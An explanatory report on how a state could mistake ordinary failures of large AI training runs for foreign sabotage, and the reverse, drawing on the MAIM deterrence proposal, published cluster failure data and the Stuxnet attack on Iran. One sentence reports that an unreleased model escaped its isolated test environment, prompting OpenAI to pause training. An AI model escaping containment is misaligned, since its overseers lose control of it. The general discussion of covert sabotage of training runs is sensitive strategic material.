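# Mistaking AI training failures for foreign sabotage, and sabotage for failure

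## Why a failed training run could become an international accusation

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of chips together for weeks or months. These training runs often fail because hardware breaks or the software contains a mistake. Since 2025, writers on strategy in the United States have discussed another cause, sabotage by a rival state that wants to stop or delay the model. If states come to threaten one another's AI projects this way, a government whose most important training run has failed will have to judge whether the cause was an accident or an attack, and it can mistake either one for the other.

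Almost none of this has happened yet. The evidence on how such a judgement might go comes mainly from related subjects: records of ordinary failures in training clusters, Iran's experience of sabotage in its nuclear programme, cyber conflict between states, and formal models of how rivals interpret each other's actions.

A model in training is a very long list of numbers, called weights. At each step the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), work through a batch of data, measure how badly the current weights predict it, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The chips then exchange results so that they all start the next step from the same point, which is why one failed chip can halt thousands of others. An event that stops the run and forces a restart is called an interruption. To limit lost work, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and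 any other data needed to resume. After an interruption, engineers replace the faulty part, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since. With a checkpoint every hour, a crash loses at most an hour of computation, plus the time for the repair and restart.

Other faults let the run continue with slightly wrong numbers, and the engineers notice only that the error has stopped falling or that the finished model is worse than planned. Checkpoints help much less with these faults, because every copy saved after the problem began contains the damage, and the engineers may not know when it began.

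Imagine a training run that is the largest in its country and in which the government has a large stake. In the seventh week, the error starts to climb. The engineers go back to a checkpoint from two days earlier, but within a day the error climbs again. GPUs have also been failing more often than they did in the first month. After three weeks of trying to fix the problem, the company gives up. All this could be explained by a batch of poor chips, a bug in a recent software update, or an intruder who altered the same software. Officials want to know which it was, and their answer could turn out in four ways.

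| | The government reads it as an accident | The government reads it as an attack |
|---|---|---|
| **It was an accident** | Correct: engineers repair the fault and start again | False alarm: the government suspects or accuses a rival that did nothing |
| **It was an attack** | Missed attack: the intruder keeps its access and can strike again | Correct, although the government must still work out who did it |

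A false alarm harms relations between states, because the accused rival knows it is innocent and may well see the accusation as a pretext. A missed attack does more of its damage at home, where engineers fix the wrong problem and leave the next run exposed to the same intruder. A government that simply becomes more suspicious will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and one that becomes more relaxed will do the reverse. Better evidence can reduce both errors. Officials may leave the question open, but they still have to decide whether to restart on the same machines, which means acting as if one of the answers were true.

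### A proposal to make rival projects fail

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that states would deliberately sabotage each other's AI projects, and should make this known in advance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper is concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state with sole control of such a system might develop weapons that undo nuclear deterrence, while a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone else. Both risks give rivals a motive to stop the project, and they have the means because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. A state that understands this should not bid for dominance. The paper calls the resulting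 standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because any attack would bring ruin in return.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) acknowledge in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the parallel with nuclear deterrence is loose. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disrupts a project before it succeeds. They prefer the comparison with American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that sabotage should be feasible because the hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously and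 so design their own successors.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder of measures a state can take against a rival's AI project. The first is espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. Next comes covert sabotage, which is deliberate damage meant to look like an accident or to be deniable. Hackers or insiders might tamper with the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues also list degraded training runs and GPUs that fail more often among the covert acts. If covert measures prove too weak, a state can move on to overt cyberattacks, for instance against a datacentre's cooling or power, and then to physical attacks on the datacentre itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar ladder and adds poisoning training data on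 the internet and interfering with chip manufacture.

Almost all the difficulty in the table comes from covert sabotage, since a missile leaves little doubt that somebody attacked. The two symptoms just named, a run that goes badly and chips that break too often, are the ones the engineers saw in the imaginary case. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this resemblance helps the attacker, because the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without bugs, which provides "cover to many cyberattacks". They compare such operations with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Their argument about AI is based on how training works, not on any known case of an attacker hiding behind a training failure.

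Espionage makes the investigator's job harder. Barnett and Scher point out that mutual threats of sabotage largely depend on security that is strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for states to see and damage one another's projects. Under those conditions, a team that searches for a foreign intruder after a failure has a fair chance of finding one, but the intruder may only have read data without changing anything.

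### A public threat and a hidden act

A threat deters only those who know of it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a March 2025 opinion article in Time that presented the paper to general readers, urges that the United States "must make clear" that a destabilising rival project will provoke retaliation. Barnett and Scher add that there must be clear red lines, which each side can monitor and has communicated to the other. The deterring state also needs a credible ability to act, such as by corrupting a training run, and the will to follow through, and the threatened loss has to be large enough to matter. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for more than publicity. They want each side's readiness to "maim" AI projects to be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know of it and each knows that the other knows.

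Covert sabotage, on the other hand, works only while the victim fails to recognise it. Suppose the rival did spoil the imaginary run. If the government takes the failure for an accident, the rival gains some months, but nobody receives a warning and the company begins again. If the government recognises the attack, it has its warning, but the rival loses its secrecy and probably its method too, since the engineers will now fix the weakness it exploited. A state that sabotaged a run to demonstrate its ability would therefore use up part of that ability. Barnett and Scher leave open whether sabotage stays viable once each side has used its existing methods and strengthened its defences.

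Hendrycks and colleagues want readiness to disable dangerous AI projects to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads such an act of "maiming" and escalates needlessly. This would help a government that has found hostile code in its training software. If it knows that its rival has a declared policy of disabling such projects, it can treat the code as a limited measure and not as the opening move of a war. But the declaration does not help a government that has found no code and does not know whether anyone attacked. That government probably fares worse, because its officials now have a ready suspect for every unexplained failure, including accidents.

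A state can try to make the general threat of sabotage known while keeping each act secret, much as states let others know that they spy without confirming particular operations. Hendrycks and Khoja take roughly this position in their reply to critics. They write that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution" (deciding whether an event was an attack and, if so, who was responsible), because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whether or not anyone can trace the sabotage.

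Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and four in five runs succeed, so each success costs $1.25 billion on average. If hidden saboteurs spoil half of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, only two in five succeed and the average cost doubles to $2.5 billion. The owner bears that cost even without learning the cause, so Hendrycks and Khoja are right that anonymous sabotage can make a project unattractive. But sabotage can deter the owner only if the owner expects it beforehand. An owner who accepts these figures expects three failures in every five runs, one from ordinary causes and two from sabotage, and will therefore presume that any given failure is twice as likely to be an attack as an accident. If the rival has in fact done nothing, the same belief that deters the owner will mislead the investigation into treating ordinary failures as sabotage.

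Attribution still matters even though the saboteur can do without it, because the victim's government cannot protest, negotiate or retaliate until it has settled on a culprit. Even if MAIM does not rely on retaliation by the deterring state, that does not limit what the victim does afterwards.

Another tension in the same essay is that Hendrycks and Khoja hold both that ambiguity can be an asset and that, where other communication has failed, early escalations can signal to a state that it has crossed a line. The signal works only if the recipient recognises it. If a training run merely goes wrong, its owner cannot learn which line it crossed, or whether there was one. The sender would have to move up to an overt attack, which carries greater risks, or privately claim responsibility for the hidden one. A private claim is weak evidence on its own, because a state could also claim responsibility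 for an accident it did not cause.

### What governments have declared

MAIM is a proposal by three private authors, who present it partly as a description, writing that it "already describes the strategic picture" in which the AI powers find themselves. In their Time article they are more cautious, and expect MAIM to become the default regime as nations recognize the possibility. Both statements are inferences from states' incentives. Barnett and Scher treat mutual sabotage as one of four scenarios for the coming years, and say they are quite uncertain about whether it is likely, what it would look like and how stable it would be. Supporters of the paper have also described MAIM as something still to be adopted; the Center for AI Safety quotes one who says that policymakers "must put this strategy into action".

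Policy discussion had moved somewhat further by August 2026, though still outside government. Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official under President Obama, now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published that month, he considers what the United States might do if China were about to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. He recommends that the government run a scenario exercise on how to prevent this, which is far short of an announced policy. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes writes that a lagging state could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".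 That forecast depends on how the victim interprets the damage.

States have sabotaged rivals' weapons programmes before. Barnett and Scher cite American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied operations against Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Only the Allied operations took place in a declared war, although Barnett and Scher say that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Because these were open attacks in an armed conflict, nobody had to work out whether the datacentres had failed on their own.

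The public record between Washington and Beijing consists of talks and warnings. CNAS notes that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that in September China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That was a warning about what American systems might do, not an accusation that Americans had wrecked a Chinese training run.

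As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted MAIM or publicly threatened to sabotage a rival's AI projects in the way it describes. Some may have secret plans, and Hendrycks and Khoja regard preparing to disrupt a rival's technology as part of the ordinary mandate of cyber commands. But MAIM depends on common knowledge, which a secret plan cannot create. No state appears to have publicly blamed a rival for a failed training run either. This is weak evidence about what officials privately believe, because companies need not publish their failures and governments can keep their suspicions to themselves.

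## How often large training runs fail, and from what causes

Anyone who suspects that an attack caused a training run to fail first needs to know the base rate, which is how often such runs fail without an attack. Several developers have published records of their failures, and the fullest come from Meta and the Chinese company ByteDance. These records provide good coverage of failures that stop a run, weaker coverage of failures that only slow it down, and very little about runs that finish with a worse model than planned.

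Because the GPUs start every step together, one of them can hold up thousands. Between steps they exchange gradients, the small changes to the weights that each GPU computes from its share of the data, and none of them can go on until they have added up all the gradients. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a delay spreads when four GPUs pass data around a ring. If the first sends slowly, the second has to wait, then the third, until all four run at the pace of the slowest. In a large cluster, a stall in one place can reach every machine within a few hundred milliseconds.

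When a GPU fails completely, the usual software stops the whole job and restarts it from the last checkpoint. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, measured how long this takes at Meta. The system has to find a replacement machine, reconnect all the GPUs and load the checkpoint, and the first training step afterwards can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. Reconnecting takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. At that scale, the whole recovery takes up to ten minutes.

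### How the failure rate grows with the cluster

Large clusters fail often even when their parts are reliable. If a cluster has *N* parts that fail independently, each after an average of *m* hours, a failure will occur about every *m*/*N* hours. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for these clusters, gives the example of network links that each last five years, or about 43,800 hours. With one link for each of 100,000 GPUs, the first failure comes after about 26 minutes.

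Real clusters follow the formula only loosely. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta figures showing that a job on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures, while a job on 16,000 GPUs averaged 2.7 hours. The larger job used about sixteen times as many GPUs, so the formula would have predicted a failure every half hour. That job was the training of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model, and its machines were evidently more reliable.

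*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 paper, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours, as well as 47 planned ones. Salpekar and colleagues describe a more recent job that Meta runs repeatedly on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, as in the Llama 3 cluster, that is about nine interruptions a day, or one every 2.6 hours, only slightly more often than in the Llama 3 run, which used about half as many GPUs.

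The table compares these two jobs with three others. The earliest is Meta's OPT-175B. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes its problems. The smallest is a South Korean cluster that Lablup studied in late 2025 and described in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). The ByteDance figures come from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The last column is the number of GPUs multiplied by the time between failures, so a higher figure means a more reliable cluster.

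| Job or cluster | GPUs | Failures recorded | Average interval | GPU-years per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, Meta | 992 | Over 40 in two weeks | About 8 hours | About 1 |
| South Korean cluster | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 78 hours | 4.5 |
| Llama 3, Meta | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Recurring job, Meta | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
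| Three-month run, ByteDance | 9,600 | 155 in three months | 14 hours | About 15 |

Some of the fifteenfold range in failure rates arises because the companies do not all count the same events. Even so, the range is too wide for an investigator to take the base rate from another company's cluster. The useful comparison is with the same machines in earlier weeks, or with a similar job on similar hardware.

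Estimates for 100,000 GPUs differ too. At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, a cluster of that size would have about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes, which implies that failures rise faster than the number of GPUs. This may be because such a cluster spans several buildings and needs more network equipment to join them. Lablup quotes a third estimate, of about 30 minutes. At these rates, the imaginary seven-week run described earlier would be interrupted roughly 1,400 to 3,900 times.

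If a run stops every 18 minutes and needs ten minutes to recover, it has only eight minutes left for training, or 44% of the time. Meta's solution is to divide the cluster into groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that a failure takes one group offline while the others continue. This raises the useful share of time to 80%. A similar design from Google, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), kept 88% of the time useful in a simulation with 1.2 million chips. Each chip failed once a year on average, which means one failed somewhere in the cluster about every 26 seconds. If developers adopt such designs widely, an ordinary chip failure will seldom stop a run, and a complete stop will be more surprising than it is now.

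### What breaks

Meta attributes 78% of interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems in both the Llama 3 run and the recurring job, but the parts involved differed greatly between the two.

| Recorded cause | Llama 3 (419 interruptions) | Recurring job (678 interruptions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU main memory | 17.2% | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal data links (PCIe) | Not listed | 18.0% |
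| Operating-system faults and reboots | Not listed | 11.4% |
| Communication timeouts | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU, other than memory | 35.3% | 7.4% |
| Software bug | 12.9% | 7.1% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Solid-state disks | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Unknown | Not listed | 1.0% |
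| Other | 14.8% | 1.9% |

(The Llama 3 paper prints 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but its count of 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.)

Faulty GPUs fell from the most common cause of failure to the fourth after Meta dealt with specific defects and began removing malfunctioning machines more aggressively. PCIe failures rose from negligible to 18%, partly because some disks could not save anything due to a bug in their firmware, the software that the manufacturer builds into them. A similar mistake by a supplier could explain the rise in GPU failures in the imaginary case without sabotage, since one mistake can break many machines at about the same time.

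The 1% under "unknown" probably understates how much Meta's engineers did not know. A communication timeout means that a timer ended the job because the GPUs had stopped exchanging data. It does not show why they stopped, and the Llama 3 paper lists its seven timeouts under "unknown". Salpekar and colleagues write that the operating-system faults usually disappeared after a reboot and may have come from hardware, software or the workload. Timeouts, system faults, reboots and the cases labeled "unknown" together make up about a fifth of the 678.

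Neither list has an entry for deliberate interference. If someone had tampered with a driver to make servers crash occasionally, Meta's system would presumably have recorded a software bug or an operating-system fault. The figures therefore measure the base rate of accidental failures only if nobody was attacking. That assumption is reasonable for these runs, but it can't be confirmed from the figures.

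Causes rank similarly on other platforms. *L4* (2025), a study of 428 training failures, found that hardware faults were the most common cause, followed by users' mistakes in settings, code or scripts. Few failures get much human attention. In the 54 days recorded for Llama 3, engineers needed to intervene significantly only three times, and automatic systems handled the rest.

### Failures with and without an error message

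ByteDance divides failures into explicit ones, which come with an error message or another clear sign of the cause, and implicit ones, in which the job hangs, slows down or starts to train strangely and the cause is hard to find. Wan and colleagues report that the company's system identified 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months. The counts in their table add up to slightly more, 39,687 and 6,096. The lower implicit figure equals the table's count of hung and slow jobs, so it seems to omit 148 cases in which a calculation gave a result that was not a valid number.

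By either count, roughly one failure in seven was implicit. These totals cover 778,135 jobs across ByteDance's whole platform, so they don't show how often a single large run fails. In the three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, Wan and colleagues record 128 explicit failures and 27 implicit ones, so the implicit share was slightly higher. Engineers usually notice an explicit failure within about a minute and locate it in two to fifteen minutes, but they took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one implicit failure by hand.

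ByteDance made this distinction to speed up repairs. A government worried about sabotage would care more about how suspicious a failure looks. A crash traced to a specific faulty part looks least suspicious, and a job that slows down or hangs looks more so. A run that finishes but produces a disappointing model can look the most suspicious, because there may be no faulty part to replace.

Most failures in the published records are crashes attributed to a specific part. In the South Korean cluster, the GPU's control software logs a numbered code when something breaks. Code 79, for example, means that the server has lost contact with a GPU, and the remedy is to restart the server. If the fault goes with a part when engineers remove it, that part largely explains the crash. Repeated trouble in a few machines is also normal. Three of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the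 times operators excluded a server from a job, though some of these exclusions were only precautions.

### Jobs that slow down or hang

When a job hangs, all the machines stop together and the faulty one looks like the rest. Deng and colleagues describe a case in which a GPU became defective during training. All the GPUs got stuck at almost the same time, no machine printed an error, and a timer ended the job after ten minutes. The engineers could not reproduce the fault until they had trained GPT-2, a small older model, on several machines for more than six hours.

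The same symptom can also have unrelated causes. Wan and colleagues studied a month of jobs that each used more than 2,000 GPUs. Infrastructure problems caused 21 of 26 hangs, and the engineers' code caused the other five. Of 62 crashes from illegal memory access, 41 came from faulty code and 21 from infrastructure problems such as defective memory hardware.

Slow jobs are very common. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs ran into an unusually slow machine, with an average delay of about 35%. In another study, slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs, mostly because the software divided the work unevenly or paused to clear its memory, and less because of broken hardware. *MCCL* cites research showing that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because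 the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat. ByteDance once traced a loss of speed to an Nvidia diagnostic tool, which had removed a setting that kept the GPUs at a fixed frequency.

Engineers tend to blame whatever changed last. In *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines*, Vashishtha (2026) recalls a firmware update that stopped automatically one night because too many machines in one zone had restarted badly. He first assumed the update had broken them, but they had hung hours before it reached them because of a hardware problem his team already knew about. The restart exposed the problem. Nobody suspected an attacker, but a security team that found an intruder's login from that night could wrongly blame the intruder if it did not check when the machines had failed.

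### Runs that finish with a disappointing model

Even when nothing malfunctions, a model can turn out worse than planned because its design was poor or its training data unsuitable. Technical problems can also do this, and some are hard to notice during the run.

Numerical errors are one example. Computers store numbers with limited digits, and training uses especially short formats to save time, so rounding errors can build up over many additions. The Llama 3 team found several such problems by dividing the work among the GPUs in different ways and comparing the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. They then switched to a longer format for adding up gradients.

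Engineers also keep changing the program during a run to make it faster or better, and these changes can introduce mistakes. ByteDance's platform recorded 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data in three months. One job on 1,000 GPUs ran in 28 separate stretches over ten days, some ended by faults and others by deliberate changes. Wan and colleagues point out that if a job fails just after such a change, it is hard to tell whether the new code or the hardware caused the failure.

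An odd batch of data, a badly chosen setting or a faulty chip can cause a loss spike, which is a sudden jump in the loss. Engineers may respond by skipping the batch or adjusting the settings. The Llama 3 team saw few spikes and never had to correct the run because of them. In extreme cases, the calculation returns "not a number", the computer's label for an undefined result. Wan and colleagues list bad data, bugs and defective hardware among the possible causes.

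Silent data corruption is the hardest of these problems to notice. A chip computes a wrong result and passes it on without raising an error. The defect may be a manufacturing flaw that the factory's tests missed, or it may develop as the chip ages, and it may appear only at certain temperatures or voltages. The error-correcting codes in computer memory give little protection because they check stored data, whereas these errors arise during calculation. Because the GPUs add up their gradients, one corrupted gradient can affect every copy of the model.

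Meta attributed six interruptions in the 54-day Llama 3 record to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it affected Gemini training every week or two. Meta's more recent job had 37 interruptions in a broader category that includes other numerical errors. These counts omit any corruption that nobody noticed. Engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

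Two groups of researchers have deliberately introduced errors to learn what unnoticed errors might do. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated defects in the circuits of an Nvidia GPU, recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output, and replayed such patterns during 7,664 complete training runs of two small models. Depending on the model and the number format, 57–76% of the runs ended within 1% of the normal score for predicting text, about as close as fault-free runs come to one another.

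How often runs crashed or finished with a changed score depended heavily on the number format. With the smaller model and a 16-bit format called FP16, 16.7% of runs crashed and 11% finished with a changed score. With an 8-bit format, 41.9% crashed and only 0.5% finished with a changed score. A crash is easier for a suspicious government to deal with than a changed score, because it is at least clear that something went wrong.

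In other runs, the loss looked almost normal throughout, while the weights drifted further and further from those of a healthy run. When Tyagi and colleagues tested the larger model on tasks such as filling in missing words in children's stories, versions with a near-normal loss still scored somewhat lower than healthy ones. An ordinary defect can therefore make a model worse in use without much effect on its training loss. But errors in no more than one step in a hundred made no measurable difference to how well the models predicted text.

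*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) did find lasting harm at about that rate. The researchers flipped single bits in the matrix multiplications that make up much of training, about once every 100 steps and for one to five steps at a time. After 10,000 steps, the loss of their smallest model was 3.61 instead of 3.50, and larger models of up to 1.3 billion weights also did worse. The damage was equivalent to losing 3,000 to 4,000 steps of training. The researchers chose the bits and operations where an error does most harm, which probably explains much of the difference from the other study. They also observed small loss spikes that were indistinguishable from those in normal training.

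Both experiments show what silent corruption can do, but not how often it spoils a real model. Their models were at least hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3, and Altenbernd and colleagues describe their error rates as stress tests, higher than those in production. Single flipped bits are also a simplification. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU at the level of individual logic gates and found that single flips make up a minority of bit-flip errors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used real defective machines instead of simulated faults. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, it found that corruption could silently lead a model to a different set of weights.

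There is no equivalent of Meta's table of interruptions for models that disappoint. Developers seldom publish a technical account of why a leading model fell short, and outsiders may mistake a deliberate delay for a technical failure. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it did so to put more resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment.

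## What Iran took for ordinary failure, and what it suspected afterwards

From about 2007 to 2010, the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm to secretly damage machines at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium. The worm's designers wanted the breakdowns to look like bad engineering, and Iran's engineers had to explain a long series of failures without knowing that the worm existed. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) describes how they reacted. The New York Times article relies on unnamed American, European and Israeli officials, so much of the story comes from the attackers' side.

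### Centrifuges that broke without an attacker

A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas at supersonic speed to separate out the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. Natanz ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. They were IR-1s, based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control system security, spent three years analysing Stuxnet and the plant it attacked. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), he writes that Iran never got the IR-1 to run reliably. He estimates that it worked at best half as well as it should have, probably because Iran lowered the gas pressure to spare the rotors.

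The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, regularly inspected the plant. Officials close to the agency said that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a year, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). About 5,900 were spinning in November 2009, so as many as 590 could fail in a year, or about eleven a week. This failure rate may include some damage from earlier sabotage.

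GPUs in a training cluster fail about as often. The Llama 3 figures imply a failure rate of roughly 9% a year, including memory faults, although some of those chips probably worked again after a restart.

Iran coped by making centrifuges faster than they broke. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and valves that cut it off from the cascade when it ran into trouble, so the others could keep running while engineers replaced it. On the control-room screens, a cut-off centrifuge appeared as a grey dot among green ones. Langner notes that grey dots are visible in official press photographs from 2008, and that Iran made no effort to hide them. If an attacker had caused a few more failures each month, the operators would have seen little change.

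### Damage that looked like wear

The first version of Stuxnet attacked the system of sensors and valves that kept the cascades running. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so that the control room saw nothing unusual. It then closed valves through which gas left the centrifuges, while more gas kept flowing in, and the rising pressure strained the rotors. The attack stopped before the gas could turn solid. Solid gas would have wrecked hundreds of machines at once, and Langner thinks the engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The strained rotors would break early, but not necessarily during the attack, so an engineer who examined the readings from the moment of a breakdown might have found nothing wrong with them.

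A simpler version followed in 2009. It raised the rotors from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later it spent fifty minutes slowing them almost to a standstill and bringing them back up. Langner found that this version did not replay false readings as the earlier one had, though many accounts say it did. It suspended the plant's own control program, so any screen that took its figures from the controller would have kept showing the last normal speed.

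Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) reproduces a magazine version of the argument, which adds that most of this money went into the pressure attack. Testing it required a working copy of an IR-1 cascade with real uranium gas. These are one analyst's inferences from the code, since no budget is public. Sanger's officials support the part about testing, as they told him that American laboratories had built replicas of the centrifuges and borrowed some that Libya surrendered in 2003.

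### How the engineers explained the failures

The first attacks, in 2008, were small. Sanger reports that American intercepts showed the Iranians could not explain them, partly because no two attacks were exactly alike. One of the planners said they had expected Iran to "blame bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". Another participant claimed that the failures made the Iranians feel stupid, and an official said that Iran had fired people. He did not say whether they were fired for carelessness, which would mean that Iran saw the breakdowns as accidents, or for disloyalty, which would mean that it saw them as sabotage.

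Other details show that at least some Iranians suspected an attack. When a few centrifuges failed, they shut down whole stands of 164 and searched every centrifuge for signs of sabotage. Rumors circulated at the IAEA that the Iranians distrusted their instruments so much that they had posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. Images from the inspectors' cameras showed that the Iranians had also removed centrifuges that had seemed to be working well.

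The Iranians had good reason to look for sabotaged parts. For years the CIA had covertly supplied Iran with faulty components and designs, and had tampered with imported power supplies so that they would blow up. Albright and colleagues mention a report of foreign sabotage to power units that Iran had bought in Turkey. But Stuxnet was in the computers that controlled the centrifuges, so taking the centrifuges apart could reveal only the damage. The Iranians were closer to the truth when they distrusted their instruments. Langner thinks that people standing in the hall could have heard 164 rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection, but nobody has reported that the observers did.

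Iran therefore missed the attack for years even though it suspected sabotage. If three centrifuges in a stand had broken, shutting down the stand took another 161 out of use. The official who described these shutdowns to Sanger said the Iranians "overreacted". They were right that someone was attacking them, but their search added to the lost production without finding the cause.

The evidence for this behaviour is uneven. The officials had taken part in a secret operation and had an interest in making it sound clever; Langner writes that they seemed eager to boast. Their claims about the Iranians' state of mind came from intercepted messages, and the story of the observers with radios was hearsay at the IAEA. The camera images are independent evidence that Iran removed working machines. It may have feared sabotage, or wanted to replace a suspect batch before more of them failed.

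One Iranian engineer did suspect malware. *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from Zetter's book on the case, describes how the attackers infected Iranian contractors whose staff might carry the worm into Natanz on flash drives. In July 2009, an engineer at one of these companies wrote on a Siemens user forum that all the company's computers were showing the same error. The problem spread when he copied files with a flash drive but not with a disc, so he concluded that it was a virus. He and his colleagues scanned the machines and found nothing. Antivirus programs look for malware that someone has already identified, so a clean scan could not rule out a new worm. The forum discussion ended without a solution.

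The number of centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz fell from 4,920 in June 2009 to 3,936 in November. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, and Albright and colleagues infer that about 1,000 had broken. Ordinary wear would have broken at most about 150 in three months. The inspectors noticed that something was badly wrong, but Zetter writes that the cause apparently mystified both them and the technicians replacing the centrifuges.

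The failures also had a plausible innocent explanation. The section that suffered most, the second Iran had built, might have contained a batch of badly made centrifuges, like the poor chips in the imaginary training run. Albright and colleagues considered this possible but unusual, because the first section had run fairly well. A bad batch also did not explain why the machines had lasted for months before failing.

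### Discovery and admission

Outsiders discovered the worm in the summer of 2010, when VirusBlokAda, a little-known security company in Belarus, found its files while investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting. The officials Sanger cites blamed a programming error for letting the worm escape from Natanz. Langner considers that technically impossible and thinks contractors' laptops carried it from one company to the next. Either way, the attack came to light through crashing computers rather than broken centrifuges. The first version was much better hidden. Someone had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, in 2007, but analysts recognised it only about six years later, using what they had learned from the newer version.

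Iran at first admitted only that the worm had infected computers belonging to staff at its Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to *Iran Blames Malware for Causing Nuclear Program Problems* (Prince, 2010). On 23 November 2010, the head of its atomic energy organisation said that Westerners had sent a virus to nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", but that Iran had caught it before it did any harm. Six days later, President Ahmadinejad said, without naming Stuxnet, that enemies had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges" with software hidden in electronic parts.

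Iran's government had reasons to play down the damage and exaggerate its vigilance, so these statements do not show when it understood what had happened. Albright and colleagues could not establish the date either. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team had run no tests of its own in 2010 and had instead followed the findings published by Langner's group. Iran then set up a military cyber unit, though in 2012 Sanger found little evidence that it had begun to strike back.

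Even after analysts had Stuxnet's code, nobody could say exactly which breakdowns it had caused. In December 2010, Albright and colleagues called the worm a reasonable explanation for the 1,000 lost centrifuges, but they could not confirm that Natanz used the power equipment it searched for. Langner wrote three years later that the problems described in the IAEA's 2009 reports could in theory have had a completely different cause.

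### How much time Iran lost

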